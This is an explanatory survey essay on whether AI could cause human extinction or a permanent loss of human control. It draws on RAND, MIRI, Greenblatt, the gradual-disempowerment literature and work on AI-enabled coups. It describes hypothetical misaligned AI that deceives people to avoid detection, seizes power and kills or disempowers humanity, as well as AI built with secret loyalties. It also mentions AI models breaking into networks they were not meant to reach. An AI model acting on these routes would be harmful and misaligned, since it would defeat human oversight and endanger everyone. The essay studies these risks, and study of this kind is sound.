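In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, described the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025). The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, so the team looked for one involving nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

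The RAND team rejected the nuclear scenario. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that the team "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Rodriguez reached much the same conclusion about nuclear war without AI.

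The team was less sure about pathogens. They couldn't rule out extinction from an AI-designed pandemic, but they couldn't determine whether it was likely. Vermeer points out that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more survivors than the few thousand he thinks could repopulate the world. Remote communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. To cause extinction, an AI would then have to reach them while the people who maintained its infrastructure were dying.

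Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat", but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about. The danger comes from the chemistry, and a human organisation with the same aim and factories would pose it too.

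An AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 show that a model can enter a computer network it was never supposed to reach, but running a chemical industry in secret would be much harder. Still, Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

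The study is good evidence that a careless AI could not wipe out humanity by accident, at least in the three ways it covers. It is weaker evidence that the overall risk is small, because a threat can be quite likely and still not meet a standard as demanding as "conclusively". The team also acknowledged that a capable adversary would probably combine several methods, so no single method would have to reach everyone.

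The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, published a reply the following month. It objected that the team had tried to guess the methods of something much cleverer than themselves, and had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three. Its main objection was that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. People who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. By the Observatory's calculation, killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to take control. The Observatory argued that an AI in control of the world could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

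Rotterdam is a single, convenient example. German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain over the following year, and Britain did not surrender. Still, the reply exposes a gap in RAND's argument. An AI that had won control would already have the physical systems on RAND's list. It would no longer need to hide, and could spend decades building machines to replace its human maintainers. Of the four requirements, only the objective would still be in doubt. But as a reader of the reply pointed out in RAND's defence, the reply assumes that the AI has taken control, which may be the hardest part and which RAND did not set out to assess. Combining the two arguments requires estimating the chance of a takeover first, and then asking what the AI would want to do with the people it ruled.

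### The argument that nobody would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, think everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They argue this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also sets out the case.

The argument begins with training. Developers can reward an AI for behaving well, but they have no method for giving it a particular goal or checking which goals it has. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence would probably acquire goals that coincide with good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour once it has more options.

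More resources and more control would help an AI achieve nearly any goal, so the argument does not depend on what the AI's goals are. MIRI describes three ways in which an AI's pursuit of resources and control would be fatal to people. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for its own purposes. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first a reason to remove people. Even an AI that had nothing to fear from people might expand its factories so fast that their heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within months. An AI could do any of this without hating people, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it.

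In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI could kill everyone even if it left the Earth alone and mined asteroids instead, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with equipment to collect solar energy. He also thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them forever in case they built a rival.

An AI in control might keep people alive if they made themselves useful enough to it. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI replies that this principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has. People stopped "trading" with most horses once they had cars. Soares adds that the remaining horses are mostly there because some people like them, and he agrees that an AI that liked having people around would not kill them.

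On whether people could resist, MIRI suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, since experiments take time, but still expects the gap to be decisive, much as a modern army would defeat a medieval one.

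There is a strong argument that everyone would die if an AI were completely indifferent to people and powerful enough to do as it pleased. Even some of the argument's main critics accept this, but they dispute that an AI would be completely indifferent. An AI trained on vast amounts of human writing might care about people a little, and perhaps that would be enough for it to keep them alive.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to care about humans even a little. If it did, they expect its other preferences would distort that care. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly alter people. An AI could also interpret even "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It might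 grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

These examples are better evidence against a good future than against survival. In several of them people are still alive, though badly governed or altered. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples are not predictions, and they don't expect events to start down this path. But if the AI did care in some odd way, the variety of odd ways it could care would make a wonderful future unlikely, but wouldn't make extinction nearly certain. When pressed in the discussion below his essay, Soares conceded that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He hadn't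 thought much about the details, because he thinks they matter little next to the loss of everything else.

### Why an AI might spare people

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, published Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in autumn 2025. Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with people and keep their side. He estimates that, on average, about half of the people alive would die, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as a careful guess, useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

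Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that destroys the human habitat | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | No figure given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

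If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, close to his rounded figure of 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

He would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains so that they approved of it. But he would count them as alive if the AI had scanned their brains and was running them as software, provided they had agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over. He defines extinction as nobody being left alive, even as software, within 300 years of the takeover.

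The case for survival rests on how little an AI would have to give up to keep people alive. An AI that expanded across space could build shelters and move people into them before it ruined the Earth's surface. Greenblatt estimates that this would delay the expansion by less than a year, probably less than a month, and that the AI would give up less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Leaving the Earth intact would mean giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth.

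Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in his reply to Soares. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and argued that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, avoiding the deaths of strangers they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He could not think of any plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let anyone be confident it would not care even that much.

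There are two main reasons why an AI might make the effort to keep people alive. It might care about them for their own sake, or somebody else might reward it for doing so. The reward could come from aliens the AI meets one day who value other civilisations. It could also come through what decision theorists call *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, the AI might spare people because it expects distant civilisations to do something it wants if, and only if, it is the kind of AI that spares people.

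Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 75% that industrial expansion does not kill a large share of humanity. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would be enough at about 80%. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then raises the estimate to about 75% because some AI systems might care a lot and others might not want to expand quickly.

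A small motive to keep humans alive could fail in several ways. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Several AI systems might be racing each other, and any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. Christiano thought conflict between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AI might also never act on the motive, just as human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny goals unrelated to the rest of their work.

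Small motives would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might need to kill a great many people to win, while a far stronger one could take control without doing so. Failed attempts by weaker systems could also kill many people. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured by human coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and a world that will trade with them, and an AI with its own robots might want neither. Greenblatt replied that coups are not massacres even in some countries where most of the wealth comes from minerals and the rulers need few citizens. An AI that can build up power gradually may also avoid killing anyone until late, because mass deaths would provoke a response.

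Another commenter argued that an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't necessarily spend a small fraction of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Likewise, if sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI that valued the galaxy even a little more than the Earth would take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet in exchange for an extra galaxy, even if they were otherwise keen to maximise what they own, and he thinks AI systems could plausibly come to respect existing beings in this way. The fact that an AI would give up little by sparing people therefore protects them only if its values take that particular form.

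People's treatment of animals does not clearly support either side. Societies spend far more than a millionth of their income on animal welfare, which fits the argument from small motives, but they spend much more on raising animals for meat. A weak preference for someone's well-being may not help if a stronger preference conflicts with it, so the case for survival also depends on the AI wanting nothing in particular from people.

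In the same discussion Greenblatt became a little more pessimistic. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and left extinction at about 25%. He put the chance that an AI cares enough for its own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that acausal trade gives it enough reason at about 75%, if the AI takes such trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. His estimates therefore depend heavily on trade with beings that nobody has ever observed. Without that trade, the chance that a motive exists and suffices is about 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%, and industrial expansion would probably kill most people. A reader who finds acausal trade unconvincing should therefore expect something much closer to MIRI's outcome than Greenblatt does, though still well short of certainty.

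### Few deaths or nearly everyone

A LessWrong contributor who largely admires Greenblatt's work argued in 2026 that superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them as a threat. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect a city completely until the day it loses. The contributor compares this with air accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impact speeds and angles would kill roughly half the passengers.

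The contributor also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. When current systems defy people, they often seem confused or seem to have slipped into a malicious character, and an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

The contributor's overall estimates are:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people
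- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%
- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny number of survivors living as if in a zoo, with no power at all.

If there is a takeover, the contributor expects about 89% of people to die. This assumes that every takeover belongs to one of the last two groups, which together make up 37%, and that half of humanity dies on average in the 8% group, so the expected share killed is (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37. On these assumptions, nearly all the futures with few deaths are ones in which people never lose control. Given a takeover, the chance of extinction or a human zoo would be 29 out of 37, or about 78%. This is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction, because it includes futures in which people survive in a zoo.

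The air accidents are only an illustration, since nobody knows how an AI's abilities and intentions would be distributed. The argument about resistance is better, but it assumes that people would see the danger while they could still act. An AI that had gained power gradually, with the help of people who trusted it, might meet little resistance and have little reason to kill. The two estimates also disagree less than they seem to about what the outcome would look like. Greenblatt's 50% is an average over very different futures and doesn't imply that half of humanity is likely to die. His figures do give intermediate outcomes a higher probability, including a chance of about 10% that industrial expansion kills a large share of people but not everyone.

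### Surviving without control

An AI takeover that kills nobody can still be an existential catastrophe, because people may lose control permanently. Greenblatt writes that even without extinction, a takeover would disempower people and probably make the future much less good. In a footnote to an essay on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale for people to live in a "terrarium" when they could have filled the stars with life.

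The expected-value test gives the same answer over a wide range of assumptions. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people stay in control, 0 if they die out and 5 if they survive in a small reserve under AI rule. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to the reserve, the future's expected value is 0.75 × 5, or 3.75. If the chance of extinction is 90%, the expected value is 0.5. Both losses are more than 96, so the takeover is existential even if α is 0.9. This helps explain why Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what people do about AI.

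For the people alive at the time, the death toll would matter enormously. With 8.2 billion people in the world, the difference between 50% and 90% expected deaths is more than 3 billion lives. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter said that someone who is really worried about the galaxies would therefore mislead people by telling them they will almost certainly die, and compared this to saying that missing a climate target will soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge. He believes nearly every future he can foresee after a takeover involves something he would call death, and he suspects most people would care about more than their own families if they thought about it. But the commenter is right that the two claims need separate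 evidence, because good reasons to expect permanent disempowerment are not automatically good reasons to expect a massacre.

The same commenter pointed out that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human being using far less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would not need to kill people to be safe from them. Such policing would also make a rebellion almost hopeless, so the loss of control would probably be permanent. The more powerful the AI is, the more easily it can let people live, and the less chance they have of ever removing it. A weaker AI might kill more people in taking over, but people would have a better chance of winning control back.

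An AI takeover is most likely to be reversible if it happens early. People might recover if the AI still needed them to run power stations and make chips, if it controlled only some countries, or if other capable AI systems remained on their side. Such a takeover could kill millions but leave humanity's long-term future largely intact, which would make it a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If people regained control against long odds, whether the takeover counted as existential would depend on whether one judges by expected value or by the value actually lost, as it does for a dictatorship.

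A permanent AI takeover might also not be an existential catastrophe if the AI ruled well. A reader of the Slashdot post *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, about people who welcome humanity's replacement by machines, brought up the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks. In these books, vastly superior AIs run a society in which people can have almost any material thing they want. If such a future were worth 80 on the scale above, and every other result of a takeover were worth nothing, a 12.5% chance of it would bring the expected value to 10, just enough to stop the takeover from being existential at α = 0.9. At α = 0.5, the chance would have to be 62.5%. Someone who thinks a future without self-government is worth much less than 80 would need a higher chance, and might conclude that no chance is high enough.

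Greenblatt's reasons for expecting survival give little support to this hope. They show that an AI might give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, which could mean no more than a comfortable reserve. To leave people most of what they could have achieved, the AI would have to care about them a great deal, and in roughly the way they would want. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about odd preferences applies most directly to this second condition. Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that an AI would be willing to use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. Even a thousandth is a small share, but a thousandth of the reachable universe would support a civilisation far larger than the present one. Whether people would then have lost most of their future depends on whether value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

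The last possibility is that people lose control and the AI systems that replace them create a future worth having. On Greaves's definition, this need not be an existential catastrophe, even if every human dies. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another essay on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, describes an argument between Larry Page, a founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares care about nonhuman minds too, but they see no conflict between protecting people now and wanting the distant future to go well, because they think holding off from superintelligence would serve both aims. A takeover would turn out well in this way only if the AI systems were capable of lives that are good for them.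 Being intelligent and numerous would not be enough, and competition for power does not select for the capacity to have such lives.

All of these cases assume that AI systems seize power against people's wishes. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes newer work on how people might instead give up their agency gradually, with no clear moment when they lost it. That work is by Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, and Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study.

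## Permanent loss of human control without a collapse

If people give up control gradually, there may be no disaster to recover from. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, people first transfer important decisions to AI systems, then their own influence erodes, and finally they lose every realistic means of getting it back. Only the last step can make the outcome existential.

Risk estimates can easily miss such an outcome. If E is an existential outcome and C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, then

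P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Multiplying the chance of a great disaster by the chance that people fail to recover from it gives only part of the total chance of permanent loss. If those chances are 10% and 5%, their product is 0.5%. A 2% chance of permanent loss without a disaster would raise the total to 2.5%, five times as high. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that leaving out this second possibility amounts to assuming its chance is zero.

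### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in two ways. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, usually brought about by a superintelligence that spreads through the world's systems faster than anyone can respond. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, to which no single emission contributes much.

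Her example, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. At first these are separate problems. Fake videos and personalised propaganda make public debate nearly impossible, while criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

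The problems then make each other worse. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Finally, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information start rioting. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

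The branching model of cascading failures shows why small harms can add up in this way. Suppose each problem adds 0.1 to m, the average number of further failures that one failure causes. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average size of a cascade from 2 failures to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the average from 5 to 10. If m then rises to 1, the average has no limit. An attack that society would have absorbed ten years earlier could now bring it down, even though nothing in those ten years looked decisive.

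Kasirzadeh gives too little support for the word "unrecoverable". She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why survivors could never rebuild. Covid is also a weak example, because the economies it disrupted recovered. Years of distrust and weak institutions would probably slow rebuilding, but that is far from making it impossible. Her scenario plausibly explains how a global catastrophe could build up, but whether it would be existential depends on the same evidence about recovery as any other collapse.

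### Gradual disempowerment

Another gradual route to permanent loss of control need not involve a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people to run them, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, capable and reasonably content. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it. The conference version of the paper is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

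Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work, people have less to spend and production follows their wishes less closely. Culture depends on people too, since ideas that ruin those who hold them tend not to last. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, calls it a great point that culture has had to keep people economically productive and will no longer have to once AI makes human labour obsolete.

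The state is the clearest example of the whole process. Governments need people to pay taxes and to work as officials, judges, soldiers and police officers. In the rich countries of the OECD, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income tax and social security contributions, which people pay mostly out of their wages. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects therefore loses revenue and recruits if he ruins them.

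AI then takes over these contributions one at a time. Companies that run on AI pay a growing share of taxes. AI systems process benefit claims, draft laws and advise ministers, because they are cheaper and faster than officials and because rival governments use them. Each change may be sensible, and voters may support it. After enough of these changes, the government can function with very little help from its citizens.

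People can still vote, but their votes have less effect. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, the laws may become too complicated for anyone to follow, so that voters and ministers have to ask an AI what a law does. The government also becomes harder to resist. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and rulers who know this are more careful. Rulers have less to fear if machines do the policing and surveillance identifies the organisers of a protest before it starts.

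By this stage the state can drift away from its citizens' interests without anybody intending harm. It still has to raise revenue, keep order and compete with other states, but its citizens' welfare no longer helps much with any of these. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have hardly any influence compared with AI systems. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "cattle in an industrial farm".

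Today the economy, the state and culture can often correct one another. Voters can tax a company that harms them, and journalists can expose a corrupt minister. If all three drift out of human control together, these corrections may fail. AI companies could fund the politicians who regulate them, while AI-written media shape what voters think of both. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, people could lose control in this way even if every AI does exactly what it's told.

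It is uncertain how much governments would change if they stopped needing people. Countries that live on oil give some evidence, because their rulers can do without most taxes, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Governments in many democracies also treat pensioners well, although most pensioners don't work, because they vote. These examples are good reasons to doubt that drift is inevitable, particularly where democratic institutions are strong before AI arrives. They are weaker evidence about a state that needs nobody, because Norway still needs Norwegians as soldiers and officials, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

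### How AI could keep a regime in power

Rulers could also use AI deliberately to make their power permanent. Regimes have usually ended because the leader died, soldiers and officials defected, the population revolted, or a foreign rival defeated or outperformed them. AI could weaken all four threats, though not equally.

Defection has been the most common way dictators were overthrown. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign interventions 16. A coup often replaces one dictator with another, so these figures overstate how often defection ended the regime itself. Still, every ruler has had to keep the loyalty of many people. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed within three days, partly because elite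 troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI systems can replace soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading thousands of others to help. They describe three sources of danger. A head of state or the head of an AI company might have AI systems built that are openly loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that other people then install in the army or the government. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. None of these requires an AI with ambitions of its own, unlike the AI takeovers that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

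The same dependence on AI could make a coup harder. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best ones. An army of machines that reliably refused illegal orders might be harder to misuse than a human army. But somebody has to decide which orders are illegal, and whoever can retrain the machines can change which orders they refuse.

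AI could weaken the threat of revolt by finding organisers early and policing without human officers. It could also make the leader's death matter much less. A successor usually has different aims or has to make concessions to win support. Finnveden, with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could store a detailed set of aims without error and keep applying them for millions of years or longer. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its aims, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The chance that a majority is corrupt in a given year is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. This method would fail if a flaw affected every copy.

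The threat from foreign rivals is the hardest to remove. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of ending each year: 2% from the leader's death, 2% from defection, 0.5% from revolt and 0.5% from foreign rivals. It has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI removes every threat except foreign rivals, it has an even chance of lasting about 140 years. That is an appallingly long time to live under tyranny, but it is far from permanent. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk from all causes would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

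Permanent lock-in probably requires a regime that rules the whole world, or an agreement among all the major powers to defend the same arrangement. *AGI and Lock-In* explicitly requires the long-lived institution it describes to be strong enough to defeat every challenger. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century. He wrote that his treatment had been "pretty hand-wavy" and that only informal notes by Riedel supported it. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel later co-wrote, strengthens the case that a locked-in world is technically possible, but it provides less evidence on how likely anyone is to win the power needed to create one.

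### What could make the loss permanent

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person or group in control has to notice what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. People would need the same abilities to reverse a loss of control. They would have to realise that they had lost it, agree on a different arrangement and put that arrangement into effect.

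*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could lose these abilities through ordinary decisions. An institution treats human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypasses it. Its staff then get less practice and their judgement worsens, which makes bypassing them again more reasonable. Eventually people lack the "expertise, social standing, and cognitive infrastructure" to contest the AI's decisions, even though they keep their votes and official titles.

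This loop could last a very long time, but loss of expertise alone is unlikely to be permanent, because people can relearn what their grandparents knew, especially with records and AI tutors. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to keep preventing them. A regime or an AI system might do so on purpose. Competition might also do it, because a country that returned its army to human command while its rival did not could lose the next war. Rival countries could still go back together, provided their governments can still make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

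People could also regain control through their bargaining power. Many economists and heads of AI companies expect people to keep some of this power because AI will still depend on them. The economics writer Noah Smith, for example, argues that there may be well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at every task, since the total amount of AI is limited. But he acknowledges an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because it might then be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

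Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this hope with a model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, a deal can leave both sides better off only when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Here θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could achieve without people, x̄ is the share of resources that people need to keep supplying their labour and institutions, and x_h is the share that would make them as well off as before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before, so x_h is 10%. Suppose x̄ is 5%. An AI that could produce 80% of its maximum alone would gain by giving people 15%, since it would keep 85%, but one that could produce 95% alone would lose by giving them even 10%.

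People might still have the power to do damage. If the AI needs nothing from them, they can get a deal as good as life before AI only if the AI would lose more than x_h, which is a tenth of its output in this example, when relations broke down. Without either kind of leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them, and that care might not last either. In the model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, so a population of AI systems that cares about people will keep doing so only while somebody reliably penalises the variants that care less. Developers might retire those variants, or customers might stop using them.

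Mohseni assumes that AI will become less dependent on people and harder for them to hurt as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on them. How bad the outcome is also depends on what it is compared with. A deal that gives people 11% of the resources leaves them better off than before AI, although they have lost control of the other 89%. People who are slightly worse off than today have not necessarily lost most of their future. The model is therefore better evidence about whether people could change their situation than about how much value the situation destroys.

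### Resistance, politics and delegation

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the resistance that would slow or reverse the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

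His criticism is a little too strong in Kasirzadeh's case, since she allows for local recoveries, but it is still a good reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly into powerlessness. Resistance is most likely to succeed early, while AI companies and governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Mohseni mentions a related result from the theory of conflict. A side growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the side growing weaker may prefer to act while it can.

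The historical examples are less comforting about what happens later. The machine-breakers mostly failed, as Jedlička acknowledges. Their descendants did much better through unions and elections, but the economy then could not run without their labour, and a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers. Differences between countries make a worldwide lock-in harder, but they also keep up the competition that pushes each government to hand more decisions to AI.

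A second group of critics trusts politics to solve the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that even if such companies came to control much of the economy, people would still have "the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". *Policy myopia* had already argued that people could keep the vote while the real power moved elsewhere. Wiblin's summary adds that citizens without work could become full-time activists, and that democracies trying to respect their rights might fall behind governments that restrict them. Both replies describe possibilities without showing that they will happen. Legal powers are very valuable as long as the machines and their owners obey them, because they let people reverse course without a fight.

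The remaining objection is that delegation is not loss of control. A health minister can control a health service without performing operations. Chin and colleagues agree that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one, and that humanity could stay in control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise don't require people to supervise every action, only to be able to challenge important decisions, replace the systems that make them and change the rules. If people can do all of this, they remain in charge even when they use AI very heavily.

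Chin and colleagues add the complication that control always belongs to somebody. A dictator with an obedient army of machines is in control, and so is the small group around him, while everyone else has lost it. Counting "humanity" as in control because some human gives the orders would hide the kind of lock-in that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Recoverable and existential losses

The table applies the test of reversibility to the main versions.

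| What happens | Realistic way back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate widely but keep trained staff, alternatives and the power to overrule AI | Switching back, at some cost | Dependence, with control intact |
| Accumulated harms end in a global collapse, but survivors keep enough land and knowledge | Rebuilding, perhaps over centuries | Global catastrophe |
| A dictator uses AI to secure one country | Pressure from rivals, war or reform | Severe but recoverable |
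| States no longer need their citizens, but AI systems and their owners still obey elected governments | New laws, and agreements between rival states | Severe but recoverable while obedience lasts |
| The same, but AI systems or their owners can block every attempt to change course | None | Existential if most of the future's value is lost |
| One regime rules the world with AI police, fixed aims and no rivals | None, or close to none | Existential if most of the future's value is lost |

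A tiny chance of escape would not change the last two results under Greaves's expected-value test, but it could under Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter one.

Moving from the fourth row to the fifth might involve no visible event. Elections could continue and ministers could keep signing the same papers, and for years nobody might try to do anything that the AI systems or their owners would refuse. To find out which row it is in, a government would have to try to take back control of an important decision and see whether the systems and their owners comply. The longer it waits, the harder this becomes, because fewer people remember how to do the work.

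## Loss of meaning, personal agency and inner life

Even if people remain in charge of AI, so that a government can take an important decision back from its AI systems, they could still feel that nothing they do matters, let a chatbot choose their careers and spouses, or rarely think a problem through for themselves. Some writers consider these losses as bad as extinction, while others regard them as the usual downside of a new technology.

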